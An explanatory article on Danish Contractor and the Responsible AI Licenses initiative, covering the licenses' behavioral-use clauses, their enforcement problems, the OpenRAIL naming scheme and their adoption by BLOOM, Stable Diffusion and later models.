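# Danish Contractor and Responsible AI Licenses: restricting how open models may be used

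## Who Danish Contractor is and how Responsible AI Licenses began

Danish Contractor is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He also co-founded the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers. Its members want developers to keep sharing AI code and models freely, but under licenses that legally forbid certain harmful uses. The initiative defines a RAIL license as one with behavioral-use clauses, which forbid particular uses of the licensed work or allow them only under certain conditions. If the license lets people build on the work, it must also require them to apply the same restrictions to what they build. Since 2022, developers have released some well-known models under such licenses, including the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Contractor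 signed *Responsible AI licenses*, an article for the OECD's website on AI policy, as the initiative's chair and as a co-author of the general-purpose license that was developed from BLOOM's.

### Licenses, weights and open source

Copyright attaches to a program as soon as someone writes it and gives the owner the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A software license is the owner's permission for others to do these things on stated terms. The licensor grants this permission and the licensee receives it. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which later set out the initiative's case in full, lists the minimum contents of a license as the two parties, the property being licensed and the restrictions. Those restrictions may concern territory, time, royalties or behavior. Commercial software vendors had long restricted behavior,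 for example by confining programs to a customer's internal use or to certain countries.

A licensor may be able to sue under copyright law or contract law. A licensee who copies or adapts the program outside the terms infringes copyright, and one who accepted the terms and then broke them has also breached a contract. Copyright reaches further once a work is passed on, because it applies to anyone who copies the work, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. But copyright covers a fixed set of acts (copying, adapting, distributing), and running a program to score insurance applicants is not plainly one of them. A ban on a *use* therefore probably depends more on contract than a ban on redistribution does. In the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ*, the founders said copyright law made their source-code licenses enforceable. The lawyer who drafted the licenses spoke at their launch of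 using both copyright and contract.

AI complicates this, because a trained model is more than its code. The code defines the structure of the network. The weights, or "trained model parameters" in the wording of The Turing Way's *Machine Learning Model Licenses*, are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on new data) without dealing with the developer again. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights, whatever the license. A company that offers its model only as an online service can cut off a customer who misuses it. A developer who has published the weights cannot do this and, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge, must rely on the threat of legal action.

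Nobody wrote the weights by hand, so it is uncertain whether copyright covers them. Contractor conceded in a panel discussion, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, that there were no definitive answers yet. But he said that researchers were already releasing code, data and models under open-source licenses every day, based on precedent, and that anyone who wanted to reopen the question would have to reopen it for the whole software industry. That is a fair answer to anyone who raises the doubt only about RAIL licenses, but it doesn't settle whether copyright covers weights.

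The RAIL founders came from the tradition of open-source licensing and partly broke with it. The older free-software movement, which the programmer Richard Stallman started, asks that every user have four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to give copies to others, and to publish changed versions. The Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, turns much the same ideas into criteria for licenses. Two of these criteria bar a license from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. A developer who picks an open-source license therefore gives up any right to stop an insurer, a police force or an arms manufacturer from using the software.

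Some open-source licenses also contain "copyleft" terms, which require any downstream software that reuses part of the licensed work to carry the same requirements (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*). Copyleft is meant to keep software free when others redistribute it. The RAIL founders adopted this mechanism to pass restrictions on to downstream users.

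At least one famous license tried to restrict use before theirs. The license for JSON, a format for moving data between servers and web pages, ends with the instruction that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues point out that this sentence violates the Open Source Definition, and they doubt that it achieves much, since most users can convince themselves that nothing they do is evil. The first RAIL licenses instead had long, very specific lists of prohibited uses.

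### Contractor's research

Contractor has a master's degree from the University of Cambridge and a doctorate from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, according to his biography on the RAIL Initiative's *RAIL Steering Committee* page. *MIT Technology Review* and the Indian newspaper *Mint* named him among India's top innovators under 35 in 2018. He worked at IBM Research in New Delhi when the initiative began and still listed IBM Research in India as his affiliation in 2022.

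Most of his published research concerns systems that answer questions, hold conversations or follow instructions, and little of it has to do with law. Some of the most interesting results show that these systems perform less well than they seem to. In *Neural Conversational QA*, Verma, Sharma and colleagues (2020), including Contractor, studied ShARC, a benchmark in which a program must answer questions from a given passage. They found signs that the leading neural models had learned accidental patterns in the data. They wrote a simple rule-based program to exploit those patterns, and it scored about as well as the neural models. They then built a version of the dataset with fewer of these patterns.

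Three years later, Contractor and another group of co-authors studied the ambiguity of instructions in ordinary language. In *Prompting with Pseudo-Code Instructions*, Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2023) rewrote the instructions for 132 tasks by hand as pseudo-code, an informal notation that looks like a program, and gave both versions to two families of models. The pseudo-code raised F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy, by 7 to 16 points on average on classification tasks. One of the two families was BLOOM, which carried a license of the kind Contractor had helped to invent.

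He also wrote *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* with David Yunis, Siyu Huo and Chulaka Gunasekara, a paper for the January 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It is part of his technical work on machine learning and is about how to keep a model to the tasks its deployer intends.

### The founding

The founders of the RAIL Initiative worried that developers like themselves had little or no say in how their AI software was used once they published it. The initiative gave the example of a program that makes cancer diagnosis faster and more accurate, which someone else then builds into a powerful surveillance system. Developers could usually either release their work and give up control, or withhold it and slow down science. The founders thought a license could let them share their work while keeping some control over its use.

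In VentureBeat's report on the launch, *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*, Contractor said, "We recognized the risks our work can sometimes bring to the world." He said the ethical guidelines that companies and institutes were then publishing were fruitless in the real legal world because nobody could enforce them. A license, he said, could be a more grounded way to get responsible use. Nobody had yet tested one of these licenses in court.

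The co-founders met at the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. The biographies in a later conference report list three co-founders: Contractor; Julia Haines, a user-experience researcher at Google; and Daniel McDuff, a researcher at Microsoft. Brent Hecht of Northwestern University, who co-chaired the academy, spoke for the initiative at its launch, and Christopher Hines, a patent lawyer, drafted both of the first licenses. It is less clear whether Hecht or Hines also counts as a founder.

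Accounts of the starting date differ by a year. The initiative and Contractor's OECD article both give 2019 as its founding year, while McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor, date the proposal for such licenses to 2018. Both dates can be right. According to VentureBeat, the first licenses came out of conversations with Hines over most of the preceding year, which would put the idea in 2018 and the public launch in early 2019. The RAIL Initiative's timeline lists the first prototype licenses under January 2019, and version 1.0 of the source-code license is dated February 12, 2019.

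There were two kinds of license because software can be released as a finished product or as source code. The end-user license was for the product's customers. A company could add it to its existing customer agreement, or use it alone if it had none, as the initiative advises in *AI Licenses*, its page of samples. The source-code license was for other developers, who would read, modify and redistribute the code. The founders mainly had in mind academic colleagues who publish papers and code at the large machine-learning conferences.

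They advised these developers to put a reference to the license in every file, and preferably at every function, because of how courts had interpreted copyright in software. They also discouraged people from writing their own clauses, saying that only legal experts could make them robust. Hecht told VentureBeat that the whole group thought the licenses would be controversial, and Hines predicted several legal challenges.

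### What the first source-code license forbade

The grant of rights in the RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI Source Code License v1.0* (2019) is generous. Anyone may copy the code, make derivative works from it (new works based on the old one) and distribute both, worldwide and without paying royalties. The founders considered it closest to Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source license. What sets it apart is a promise by the licensee that neither the code nor any derivative will serve a list of purposes in four areas:

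- Under surveillance, the license forbids detecting or inferring a person's legally protected characteristics, along with a long series of other facts about them, including name, address, religion, political affiliation, employment history, health and location "at any geographical level". Software may infer age and medical conditions to improve accessibility, but may not store them without the licensor's permission.
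- Under computer-generated media, it forbids making or altering realistic audio or video of people and events unless a caption, watermark or metadata file discloses that the software generated it.
- Under health care, it forbids predicting who will file an insurance claim, setting premiums, denying applications or claims, and diagnosing a medical condition without human oversight.
- Under crime, it forbids predicting that someone will commit a crime, or estimating whether they are a criminal or have already committed one. The list of data that nobody may use for predicting criminal behavior runs from names and family history to perspiration and brain imaging.

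Most of these are outright bans. The clause on synthetic media instead allows the activity if the result is labeled, and the clause on diagnosis allows it if there is a human in the loop.

The drafting is rough in places. Several of the clauses on crime are nearly identical in what they cover about facial features. More seriously, the clause on surveillance, taken literally, covers any software that infers a person's medical condition for a purpose other than accessibility. That would include the cancer-diagnosis tool that the founders gave as their example of a good use of AI, even though the clause on health care seems to allow diagnosis under human supervision. A court might read the surveillance clause more narrowly because of its heading, "Surveillance", but a hospital's lawyers would have reason to hesitate. The clause's reference to location could also worry the makers of an ordinary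 delivery app.

A licensee who passes the code on must include a complete copy of the license, which was meant to bind the next user to the same restrictions. Licensees are responsible for their own conduct and that of third parties under their control, but not for that of later users outside their control.

The license allows severe penalties. If a forbidden use occurs, the licensor may terminate the license, disable the software through built-in instructions, and take possession of all copies without notice. The licensor may also demand written proof that the licensee has destroyed every copy, notify the people affected, and publish a notice of the violation on its website for a year. (The text describes this as a violation by the licensor, apparently by mistake.) Few academics who post code online build in a way to disable it, and even fewer would know where all the copies are, so the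 typical licensor would have been unable to carry out much of this.

The license never met the Open Source Definition, because it prohibits use in whole fields, including insurance pricing. The license database that now archives the text classifies it as "Proprietary Free". The initiative used the term more loosely at first, and its *FAQ* labeled the instructions for its source-code licenses "Open Source licenses". The initiative also offered each of the four areas as a separate license, so a developer worried only about surveillance could adopt those restrictions without the rest. A revised version, 1.1, followed in November 2022.

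### From Geneva to the AAAI symposium

The founders spent the next two years looking for people to debate the licenses with. The RAIL Initiative lists an invitation to speak at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva, under June 2019, but the UN's telecommunications agency says the summit ran from May 28 to 31 (ITU, 2019). In January 2020, a working group at the engineering association IEEE began drafting a standard for such licenses.

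The initiative planned to hold its own first large meeting, an AAAI symposium, in March 2020. The pandemic delayed it until November 11 and 12, when 29 participants from AI and law met online. Contractor, Haines and McDuff wrote the account of it in Ahmad, Bagchi and colleagues' *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2020 Fall Symposium Series*. On the first day the participants tried to list harmful uses that a license might restrict. They faced the same difficulty the founders had at the start, because lip-reading software that helps deaf people could also let an employer spy on its staff. Hines and Jim Spohrer of IBM spoke about the obstacles, including how to get developers to adopt the licenses and how the new terms would interact with legislation and open-source licenses.

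The second day was more practical. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado drew lessons from Creative Commons, the family of ready-made licenses for text, images and other creative work. The participants discussed whether an organization should keep a library of standard clauses for particular uses, which developers could add to a template. They also asked whether developers could enforce the clauses as a community, in addition to relying on copyright and contract law.

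## The argument for use restrictions and how the licenses work

Contractor and his co-founders set out their case in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, circulated as a preprint in 2020 and published in 2022 at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They start from how general AI models have become. Developers can train the same or a similar network design to recognize faces, find cancerous regions in a mammogram, or pick out people and buildings from an unmanned vehicle. The designer may have intended none of these uses. Large language models make the problem bigger. They note that OpenAI's GPT-3 reportedly cost over $10 million to train, so very few organizations could build an equivalent and many would want to use this one for their own purposes.

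Ethics guidelines don't control how AI is used, because companies follow them voluntarily. A survey of 84 sets of guidelines, which the paper cites, found that most contained principles such as transparency, accountability and fairness. But critics speak of "ethics washing", in which companies make a show of good conduct and do little to practice it. Laws are binding, and the paper gives the examples of the European Union's data protection regulation and San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. But legislators deliberate slowly and often have no experience of computer science, so the law falls behind the software. A developer can also withhold a model, as OpenAI did when it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2, but then other researchers can't check the work or build on it.

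Proponents argue that a license avoids all these problems. It lets developers share a model, has legal force, and uses an existing framework, so they don't have to wait for new legislation. Each developer can also tailor the restrictions to the ways their own system might be misused.

Contractor and his co-authors offer licensing as a tool to use alongside legislation, not as a replacement for it. In *Social Context of LLMs*, Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022), including Contractor, took the same position on the license for BLOOM, calling it complementary to regulation. Its restrictions drew partly on the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. They had first thought of simply banning commercial use, but they found it hard to define, and whether a use was commercial often mattered less to the risk of harm than other features of the use. For example, an unpaid volunteer can use a model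 to harass people, and a company may do no harm by selling a translation app built on the same model.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that licenses are enforceable. A licensor has to find violations and pay for lawyers, whereas a public authority enforces a statute at public expense. Contractor and colleagues concede that licenses are only useful if someone enforces them, and that unenforced ones could make ethics washing worse. They also say that licenses "democratize" the definition of responsible use, since any developer can set terms. This gives developers a say, but the people a model affects get one only if the developer allows it. They do suggest letting people who contribute data vote on license terms.

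### From a principle to a clause

To show that ethical principles can become contract terms, the paper adapts several statements from *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Dilhac, Abrassart and colleagues, 2018). A team led from the Université de Montréal wrote the declaration after workshops with over 500 citizens, experts and other participants. One statement holds that nobody should develop AI systems to spread untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda, and that their design should help to contain such material. In the license version, the licensee promises not to use the technology to enable the distribution of "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda." A licensee who finds that this is happening unintentionally must take countermeasures, including assigning people to the problem.

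The rewriting moves the duty from a system's builders to its users. It also replaces a general aim of containment with an action the licensee must take when they discover the problem. But the clause doesn't define "untrustworthy information", so the licensee still has to guess what it covers.

The paper's other examples come from FactSheets, IBM's standard forms that developers use to report how a model was trained and tested and where it performs badly. One FactSheet describes a weather-forecasting model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and predicts very poorly elsewhere. Contractor and colleagues worry that someone might use it for storm alerts or sea navigation in another region and put lives at risk. Their sample clause forbids using the model to predict the weather anywhere outside the northeastern US. This is broader than their concern requires, since it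 also bans harmless uses such as a forecast for a picnic in Texas.

Another FactSheet covers a program that writes captions for images. It has a limited vocabulary, shows gender bias and does badly in low light. It also always produces a caption, even when the picture shows something that was not in its training data. A blind person who relied on it to cross a road could be in danger, so the sample clause forbids using it to identify things for visually impaired people. IBM Research has separately described captioning systems trained on the same image collection, COCO, as of limited use to visually impaired people, which supports the factual basis of the clause. But the clause also excludes the people who might gain most from a better version, and read literally it could stop a researcher from testing the captioner with blind volunteers.

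Contractor and colleagues say they chose these clauses to show what is possible and don't necessarily argue for them. The propaganda clause addresses users who may want to do harm. The forecaster and captioner clauses protect people from a well-meaning user who expects too much of the model. The RAIL Initiative's announcement *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which lists Contractor as a contact, gives both the user's intent and the model's technical limitations as reasons for restrictions. BigScience, the research collaboration that trained BLOOM, based some of the restrictions in BLOOM's license on the limitations stated in its model cards, which are much like FactSheets.

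The difference matters because technical limits change. Improving a model doesn't weaken the case for banning its use for harassment, and probably strengthens it. But a ban on forecasting in Texas stops making sense once someone has retrained the forecaster on Texan data, even though the license still applies to the retrained version. The RAIL Initiative advises a user who has fixed such a problem to ask the licensor for a separate license that permits the use. The licensor may not respond, however, if the research project ended years ago.

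### The exemplar license

The paper ends with a complete sample license, adapted from Apache 2.0. Accessing or using the software counts as accepting the terms. Every contributor grants the user the same broad rights as in the 2019 source-code license. Unlike Apache 2.0, the sample includes no patent license.

The user then agrees that neither they nor any third party under their control will use the software, or anything derived from it, for the listed purposes. The list has only three entries: the propaganda clause, a ban on imitating humans in a way that confuses people about whether they are dealing with an AI, and a ban on altering someone's likeness or voice to damage their reputation. A placeholder marks where the developer can add more.

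The pass-on requirement is a single sentence and works as it did in 2019. Anyone who distributes any portion of the work must include a complete copy of the license. The definition of the work covers derivatives, so the requirement also applies to modified versions, and the next recipient accepts the same terms by using the software. Contractor and colleagues compare this to version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license.

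For a forbidden use, the licensor may terminate the license and use much the same remedies as in the 2019 source-code license, from disabling the software to demanding that the licensee destroy every copy. The licensor may also "release/delete" any data collected through use of the software. The license doesn't specify who could receive the data, and releasing it could hurt the same people the license is meant to protect. Another weakness is that the remedies aren't graded. The paper advises licensors to consider different kinds of breach and how a licensee could fix each one, since a simple notice may be enough for an accidental breach, but the sample license has no warning or grace period.

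### Detecting violations and acting on them

Contractor and colleagues tell licensors to ask how they would detect a violation, what its consequences might be, and how they could enforce the license.

It is hard to catch someone who builds a spelling corrector into their own software without permission, though fairly easy to catch someone who posts a photograph online. The paper suggests that a license could require annual audits or regular reports on use. These requirements may suit a vendor with a few corporate customers, but they would be hard to impose on thousands of strangers who download a model from a public website.

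The consequences of a breach range from minor ones that a friendly notice can fix to catastrophic ones, such as the publication of the licensor's secret source code. Contractor and colleagues consider it easier to cut off a customer of an online service than to sue, which takes time and money. Developers who have published their weights can only threaten court action or private arbitration.

But the threat of litigation can partly enforce a license even if nobody sues. Corporate lawyers review the license of each piece of software before their company uses it, and they are likely to keep the company within the terms to avoid an expensive lawsuit. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* is an example of this kind of review. It considers a tool that recommends job applicants while a human makes the final decision, and refers the case to the company's open-source office because whether the license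 allows it depends on how the tool is used. It also says that anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM must apply the same license to the result.

This kind of deterrence works best on organizations that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. It will do little to stop an anonymous person from making fake pornography of a neighbor, though such people are a large part of the reason the clauses exist.

The opposite problem is a violator who is too strong. The paper gives the example of a large corporation that breaks the terms of an independent developer with few resources. It proposes that developers keep public lists of violations, with the date and nature of each one and the response they received. Contractor and colleagues doubt that naming and shaming would achieve much by itself, so they suggest that lawyers working for free could take up the more serious cases. These lawyers would look for an organization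 that appears on the list several times, or a clause that several parties have broken, and weigh the merits of the case and the severity of the harm. This would spread the cost of a lawsuit over many developers. It doesn't help with detection, though, because someone has to notice a violation before it can be listed.

Detection was still the main gap three years later. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, which Contractor co-wrote, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call the tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking." Code scanners can detect licensed software in a product, but they are less able to show what people do with it. The researchers hope that fingerprints hidden in a model, or watermarks in its output, may eventually make misuse traceable. Without such methods, they say, developers may try to make the model perform badly in forbidden areas. They also acknowledge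 that use restrictions still hadn't been tested in court.

### Naming the licenses

After BLOOM's release, the initiative kept hearing the question of whether the model was open. It was, in the sense that anyone could redistribute it and build on it, but the name "RAIL" didn't tell people that. Meta had also released models for research only, under licenses that fitted the definition of a RAIL equally well. In August 2022 the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* therefore introduced a naming scheme. A letter after the name shows what the restrictions apply to:

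- D for data used to train the model
- A for an application or online service
- M for the trained model
- S for source code

A license can cover several of these, with the letters always in this order. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts the use of both the model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means the licensor charges nothing and lets others relicense the work and its derivatives on any terms that keep the use restrictions. A research-only license can be a RAIL but not an OpenRAIL. Under this scheme, the RAIL Initiative relabeled its end-user license as a RAIL-A and its source-code license as an OpenRAIL-S.

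Data licenses, marked by the letter D, are the least developed part of the plan. The 2022 paper proposes adding use restrictions to them but describes obstacles. Wikipedia's contributors, for example, have already settled on a Creative Commons license, so they can't individually add new terms to the text, which AI developers use heavily. A dataset may also have stricter terms than the model someone trains on it.

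The naming scheme makes the licenses easier to tell apart, but the word "Open" was bound to confuse people, since an OpenRAIL isn't an open-source license. Licensors haven't always followed it either. McDuff and colleagues mention one license called an OpenRAIL that permits only research.

### A worked example

BigScience (2022) wrote the BigScience OpenRAIL-M so that developers could apply BLOOM's license terms to any model. Suppose a university lab releases a language model under this license. A software firm fine-tunes it into a chatbot and sells access over the internet. A clinic buys access and uses the chatbot to explain blood-test results to patients and advise them on what to do.

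The lab grants everyone a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free license to copy, adapt and distribute the model, plus a license to any of its patents that the model needs. It provides the model "as is" and accepts almost no liability. The use restrictions cover the model and its derivatives, but not the accompanying code, and the training data isn't licensed. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to the lab's discretion.

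**The firm** has made a derivative. The definition covers any modification of the model, and also any other model trained on its outputs or internal patterns to perform similarly. The firm would therefore have fallen under it even if it had trained a new model from scratch on text that the lab's model wrote. Selling access doesn't get it out of its duties either, because the license counts a hosted service as distribution. The firm may charge what it likes, add terms of its own and keep its improved weights secret. In return, it must

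- include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in its contract with the clinic, and tell the clinic that they apply
- give the clinic a copy of the lab's license
- mark the files it changed and keep the lab's copyright notices
- require its users to comply with the restrictions
- make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the lab's model

Its own use of the model must stay within the restrictions too.

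The clinic has broken the use restrictions. The license's attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses, from harassment and impersonation to fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. One is "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation." The 2019 source-code license allowed diagnosis under human oversight, but this clause has no such exception, so the clinic is in breach even if a doctor checks every answer. The clinic is also accountable for the chatbot's output and how it is later used. If the firm included the restrictions in its contract with the clinic, the clinic has broken that contract. The lab could argue that the clinic has broken the lab's license as well, because the license defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model in an application such as a chatbot.

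The clinic could first have asked the licensor for permission, which the RAIL Initiative invites users to do when they think a forbidden use would do no harm. The licensor can then authorize that specific case. Permission would matter most if the firm had trained its chatbot on medical texts and tested it carefully. The clause may well have reflected a weakness in the original model that the chatbot no longer had, but it would still apply without the licensor's permission.

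The lab can act against the clinic only if it finds out about the misuse. If it does, the initiative recommends a friendly conversation, with legal action only as an exception. If the firm had instead uploaded its model to a public platform without the restrictions, the lab could also have asked the platform to take it down. The license reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise," but the lab can do little with that right when the model runs on someone else's servers.

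If the case did go to court, the lab might be in a weaker position than under the exemplar license, which expressly let the licensor terminate after a forbidden use. The OpenRAIL-M has no such clause, and the only event that it says ends any of the user's rights is a patent lawsuit. It calls the copyright license "irrevocable" but also makes it "subject to" the other terms. Presumably the lab would argue that its permission never covered medical advice, and the clinic would argue that nobody can withdraw an irrevocable license, a dispute the drafters could have avoided by adding one sentence.

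The firm is much better placed to act, since it has a contract with the clinic and can close its account. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer who worked on the licenses with Contractor, sees this as a strength of the design. In *Responsible AI Licenses* (Muñoz Ferrandis, 2023), a column that Contractor reviewed, he writes that everyone who passes a model on becomes a licensor who can enforce the restrictions, so control no longer rests with the original developer alone. But he adds, "Enforcement is not a duty." The lawyer Kyle Mitchell finds the text less clear. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023), he reads it as requiring the firm to make the restrictions enforceable, but is uncertain whether the firm must ever enforce them. The firm also has a financial reason to ignore the misuse, because the clinic is a paying customer.

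## Adoption by BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and later models, and the push for standard clauses

Responsible AI Licenses first reached a large audience in 2022 with BLOOM, a language model that can write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, a year-long collaboration of around a thousand researchers, built the model. It planned to publish the weights so that people outside the project could examine the model, and it needed a way to discourage misuse without withholding them. BigScience wrote BLOOM's license with the RAIL Initiative and dated it May 19, 2022.

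The restrictions drew on BLOOM's model card, the EU's draft AI Act, scientific evidence and the opinions of participants from several disciplines, according to Jernite and colleagues. The relevant parts of the draft Act, such as Articles 5 and 6 and Annex III, named the practices it would ban or treat as high-risk. The license is stricter in places. It forbids using the model to generate information for law enforcement or asylum decisions, while the Act sets conditions, such as human oversight, for many high-risk uses.

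BigScience left the underlying source code unrestricted, having obtained it on ordinary open-source terms, as the RAIL Initiative explained.

### Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, BigScience released a general version of the license under the new OpenRAIL name, in response to confusion over whether BLOOM was open. It changed little in the text, adding the words "information and/or content" so that clauses written for a language model could also cover images.

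The developers of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, adapted BLOOM's license at almost the same time. Until then, they had given the weights only to academic researchers who requested them, and had forbidden those researchers to share them. Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, replaced these terms with the new license and credited BigScience and the RAIL Initiative. The RAIL license therefore made Stable Diffusion much more open. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI announced that people could use the model commercially, but had to include the license with every copy and make it available to users of any service built on the model.

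*CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) kept eleven of BLOOM's thirteen restrictions. It left out the ban on impersonating people and the duty to disclose that a machine generated the content. These omissions are odd because both restrictions matter a great deal for a program that can make realistic pictures of real people. The license kept the ban on giving medical advice, though few people would seek that from an image generator. The remaining bans on harassment and harmful false information cover many fake pictures. The developers also addressed part of the problem by adding an invisible watermark and a filter for explicit images to the software, although Stability AI noted that users could readily adjust the filter.

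Stability AI (2023) told Congress that Stable Diffusion was subject to "our ethical use license." But the copyright notice names two of the researchers, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, not the company. The license defines the licensor as the copyright owner or someone the owner has authorized, so it isn't obvious who would have sued a violator.

### BigCode's revision for companies

BigCode, a related project that built the programming model StarCoder, revised the license in 2023 to make it easier for companies to use, and tested some of the clauses against commercial contracts. According to the OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023), companies worried that their lawyers might struggle to match the restrictions with those already in their contracts. They also worried that having to pass on the same set of restrictions might force them to rewrite some of those contracts.

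BigCode's version lets a company put the restrictions in its own contractual wording as long as it respects them. It also adds a requirement that anyone who distributes the model include its model card, and that anyone who distributes a modified version supply a card of similar or better quality. The flexible wording probably helps adoption, but it means that customers of different companies may receive the same restriction in different words.

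That spring, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) invited researchers with accepted papers to release their code and models under another version, the AI Pubs license. In its announcement, *RAIL License* (2023), AAAI used the definition of an OpenRAIL to explain the license, although the license permits only research use.

### How many models carry the licenses

Contractor co-wrote *Position* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that counted licenses on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In January 2024, 174,163 of the site's model repositories had a license. Apache 2.0 was the most common at 38.1%, followed by RAIL licenses at 24.0% and the open-source MIT license at 17.5%. Sixteen months earlier, the RAIL share had been 1%.

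When the researchers counted downloads instead of repositories, RAIL licenses fell to fourth place, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses. Some of the most downloaded models therefore used other licenses.

The number of repositories also overstates how many developers made a deliberate choice. Text-to-image models were the most common type to carry a RAIL license, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to draw in a certain style and posts the result has to keep the use restrictions. Many of the 41,700 repositories probably inherited their license this way, which is a success for the pass-on requirement, at least on paper.

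A second count, in McDuff and colleagues' May 2025 follow-up, covered 1,704,180 repositories, almost 650,000 of them licensed. RAIL licenses accounted for 12.1% and open-source licenses for 61.5%. These must be percentages of the licensed repositories, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would exceed the number with a license, so roughly 78,000 repositories had RAIL licenses.

| Date of count | RAIL repositories | Share of licensed repositories |
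|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
| 2025 | about 78,000 (implied) | 12.1% |

The number of RAIL-licensed repositories nearly doubled after January 2024, but their share of all licensed repositories fell by half because the total grew almost fourfold. If the two counts are comparable, RAIL-licensed repositories made up only about 8% of the net increase. The follow-up describes "increasing adoption", which is true of the number of repositories but not of their share.

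The two studies may not have counted the same licenses. The 2024 study put Meta's Llama 2 license, with 3,566 repositories, in a separate category even though it contains behavioral-use clauses. Adding those repositories would raise the 2024 share to 26.0%. In the follow-up, the researchers say they do not distinguish between licenses that use the RAIL name and others with such clauses. If their 12.1% includes the Llama and Gemma licenses, the share fell more steeply than the table shows.

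But they don't list the licenses they counted, and over a quarter of the licensed repositories were in neither the RAIL nor the open-source group. If company licenses like Llama's were in neither group, more than 12.1% of the repositories had use restrictions. Open-source licenses also gained much less than RAIL licenses lost, since Apache and MIT alone already had 55.6% in 2024, which makes it harder to read the figures as a simple return to open source.

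### Seven licenses and four interviews

The licenses had also multiplied. For the 2024 study, the researchers collected 77 behavioral-use clauses from seven licenses, including those of BLOOM, StarCoder and Llama 2. (The preprint by McDuff and colleagues lists seven licenses. The conference version adds one for DBRX, a model from the software company Databricks, but keeps the old totals.) Two of the researchers coded the clauses independently, and the researchers reduced them to 22 distinct restrictions. Almost all the licenses restrict discrimination, disinformation and illegal use. Only some deal with health care or the military, and no military restriction appears in more than two licenses.

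Merging the clauses hides some differences that would matter to a user. One of the 22 restrictions covers medical advice, with exceptions for supervised research and for use overseen by a medical professional. McDuff and colleagues mark BigScience's license as having this restriction, but its clause has no exceptions, so a clinic that relied on the summary could break the license.

The researchers also interviewed four developers for 30 minutes each. Two were chief executives of AI startups, one was a research scientist and one was an AI director. Three worked in the United States and one in France. All four had released a project under a responsible AI license in the previous two years, and they said they wanted to share their work but worried about how others would use it. One, who worked on robots, wanted a restriction on physical destruction that other licenses didn't include. Another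 said that licensing was "not our expertise." A third had decided against modifying an open-source license because people would struggle to tell the versions apart.

McDuff and colleagues use this evidence to argue for "standardized customization." Every license would share a set of core restrictions in standard wording, and developers could add others from a common library to suit their field. A hospital's model and a robot would have different restrictions, but a lawyer who had read one license would recognize most of the next. Standard wording would also help people who combine several models. The combined product will most likely have to comply with the strictest set of restrictions, and software could identify that set if the clauses were uniform.

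The interviews are weak support for this proposal. Four people can show that some developers want ready-made terms, but not how many do. The researchers interviewed only developers who had adopted the licenses, not any who had considered and rejected them. They also didn't interview people who had to comply with several licenses at once, although the main argument for standardization is that such people get confused. Contractor and McDuff also helped found the initiative that promotes these licenses. The comparison of the 77 clauses is better evidence, since anyone can check the texts and see that they differ.

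### The license generator

The interviewees had suggested that a developer could make a license by ticking boxes in a questionnaire. The RAIL Initiative launched a tool of this kind on March 13, 2024. *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, by Benjamin, Cambo and colleagues, lists Tim Korjakow as the lead developer and Contractor as a contributor. A user first chooses between an OpenRAIL, a research-only license and a RAIL with other limits, then selects whether it covers a model, source code, an application or a combination. Ten restrictions are mandatory, and the user can add up to fifteen more. Each license has its own identification number and a record of the template version used, so others can trace which restrictions apply.

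In the first 14 months, people generated 308 licenses, excluding unnamed ones and those with "test" in the name. More than half covered models and nearly half covered source code. McDuff and colleagues mention projects in autonomous driving, earth observation and medical analysis, as well as a 3D model from the games company Roblox. About half of the users customized the restrictions, which suggests that the standard set is enough for many developers but not all.

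Research-only licenses were the most common choice, though, so the initiative's tool produced fewer OpenRAILs than licenses that rule out commercial use. The figure of 308 is also small compared with the tens of thousands of RAIL repositories on Hugging Face. Most of the licenses in circulation still come from a few large projects, whose drafters wrote their own clauses.

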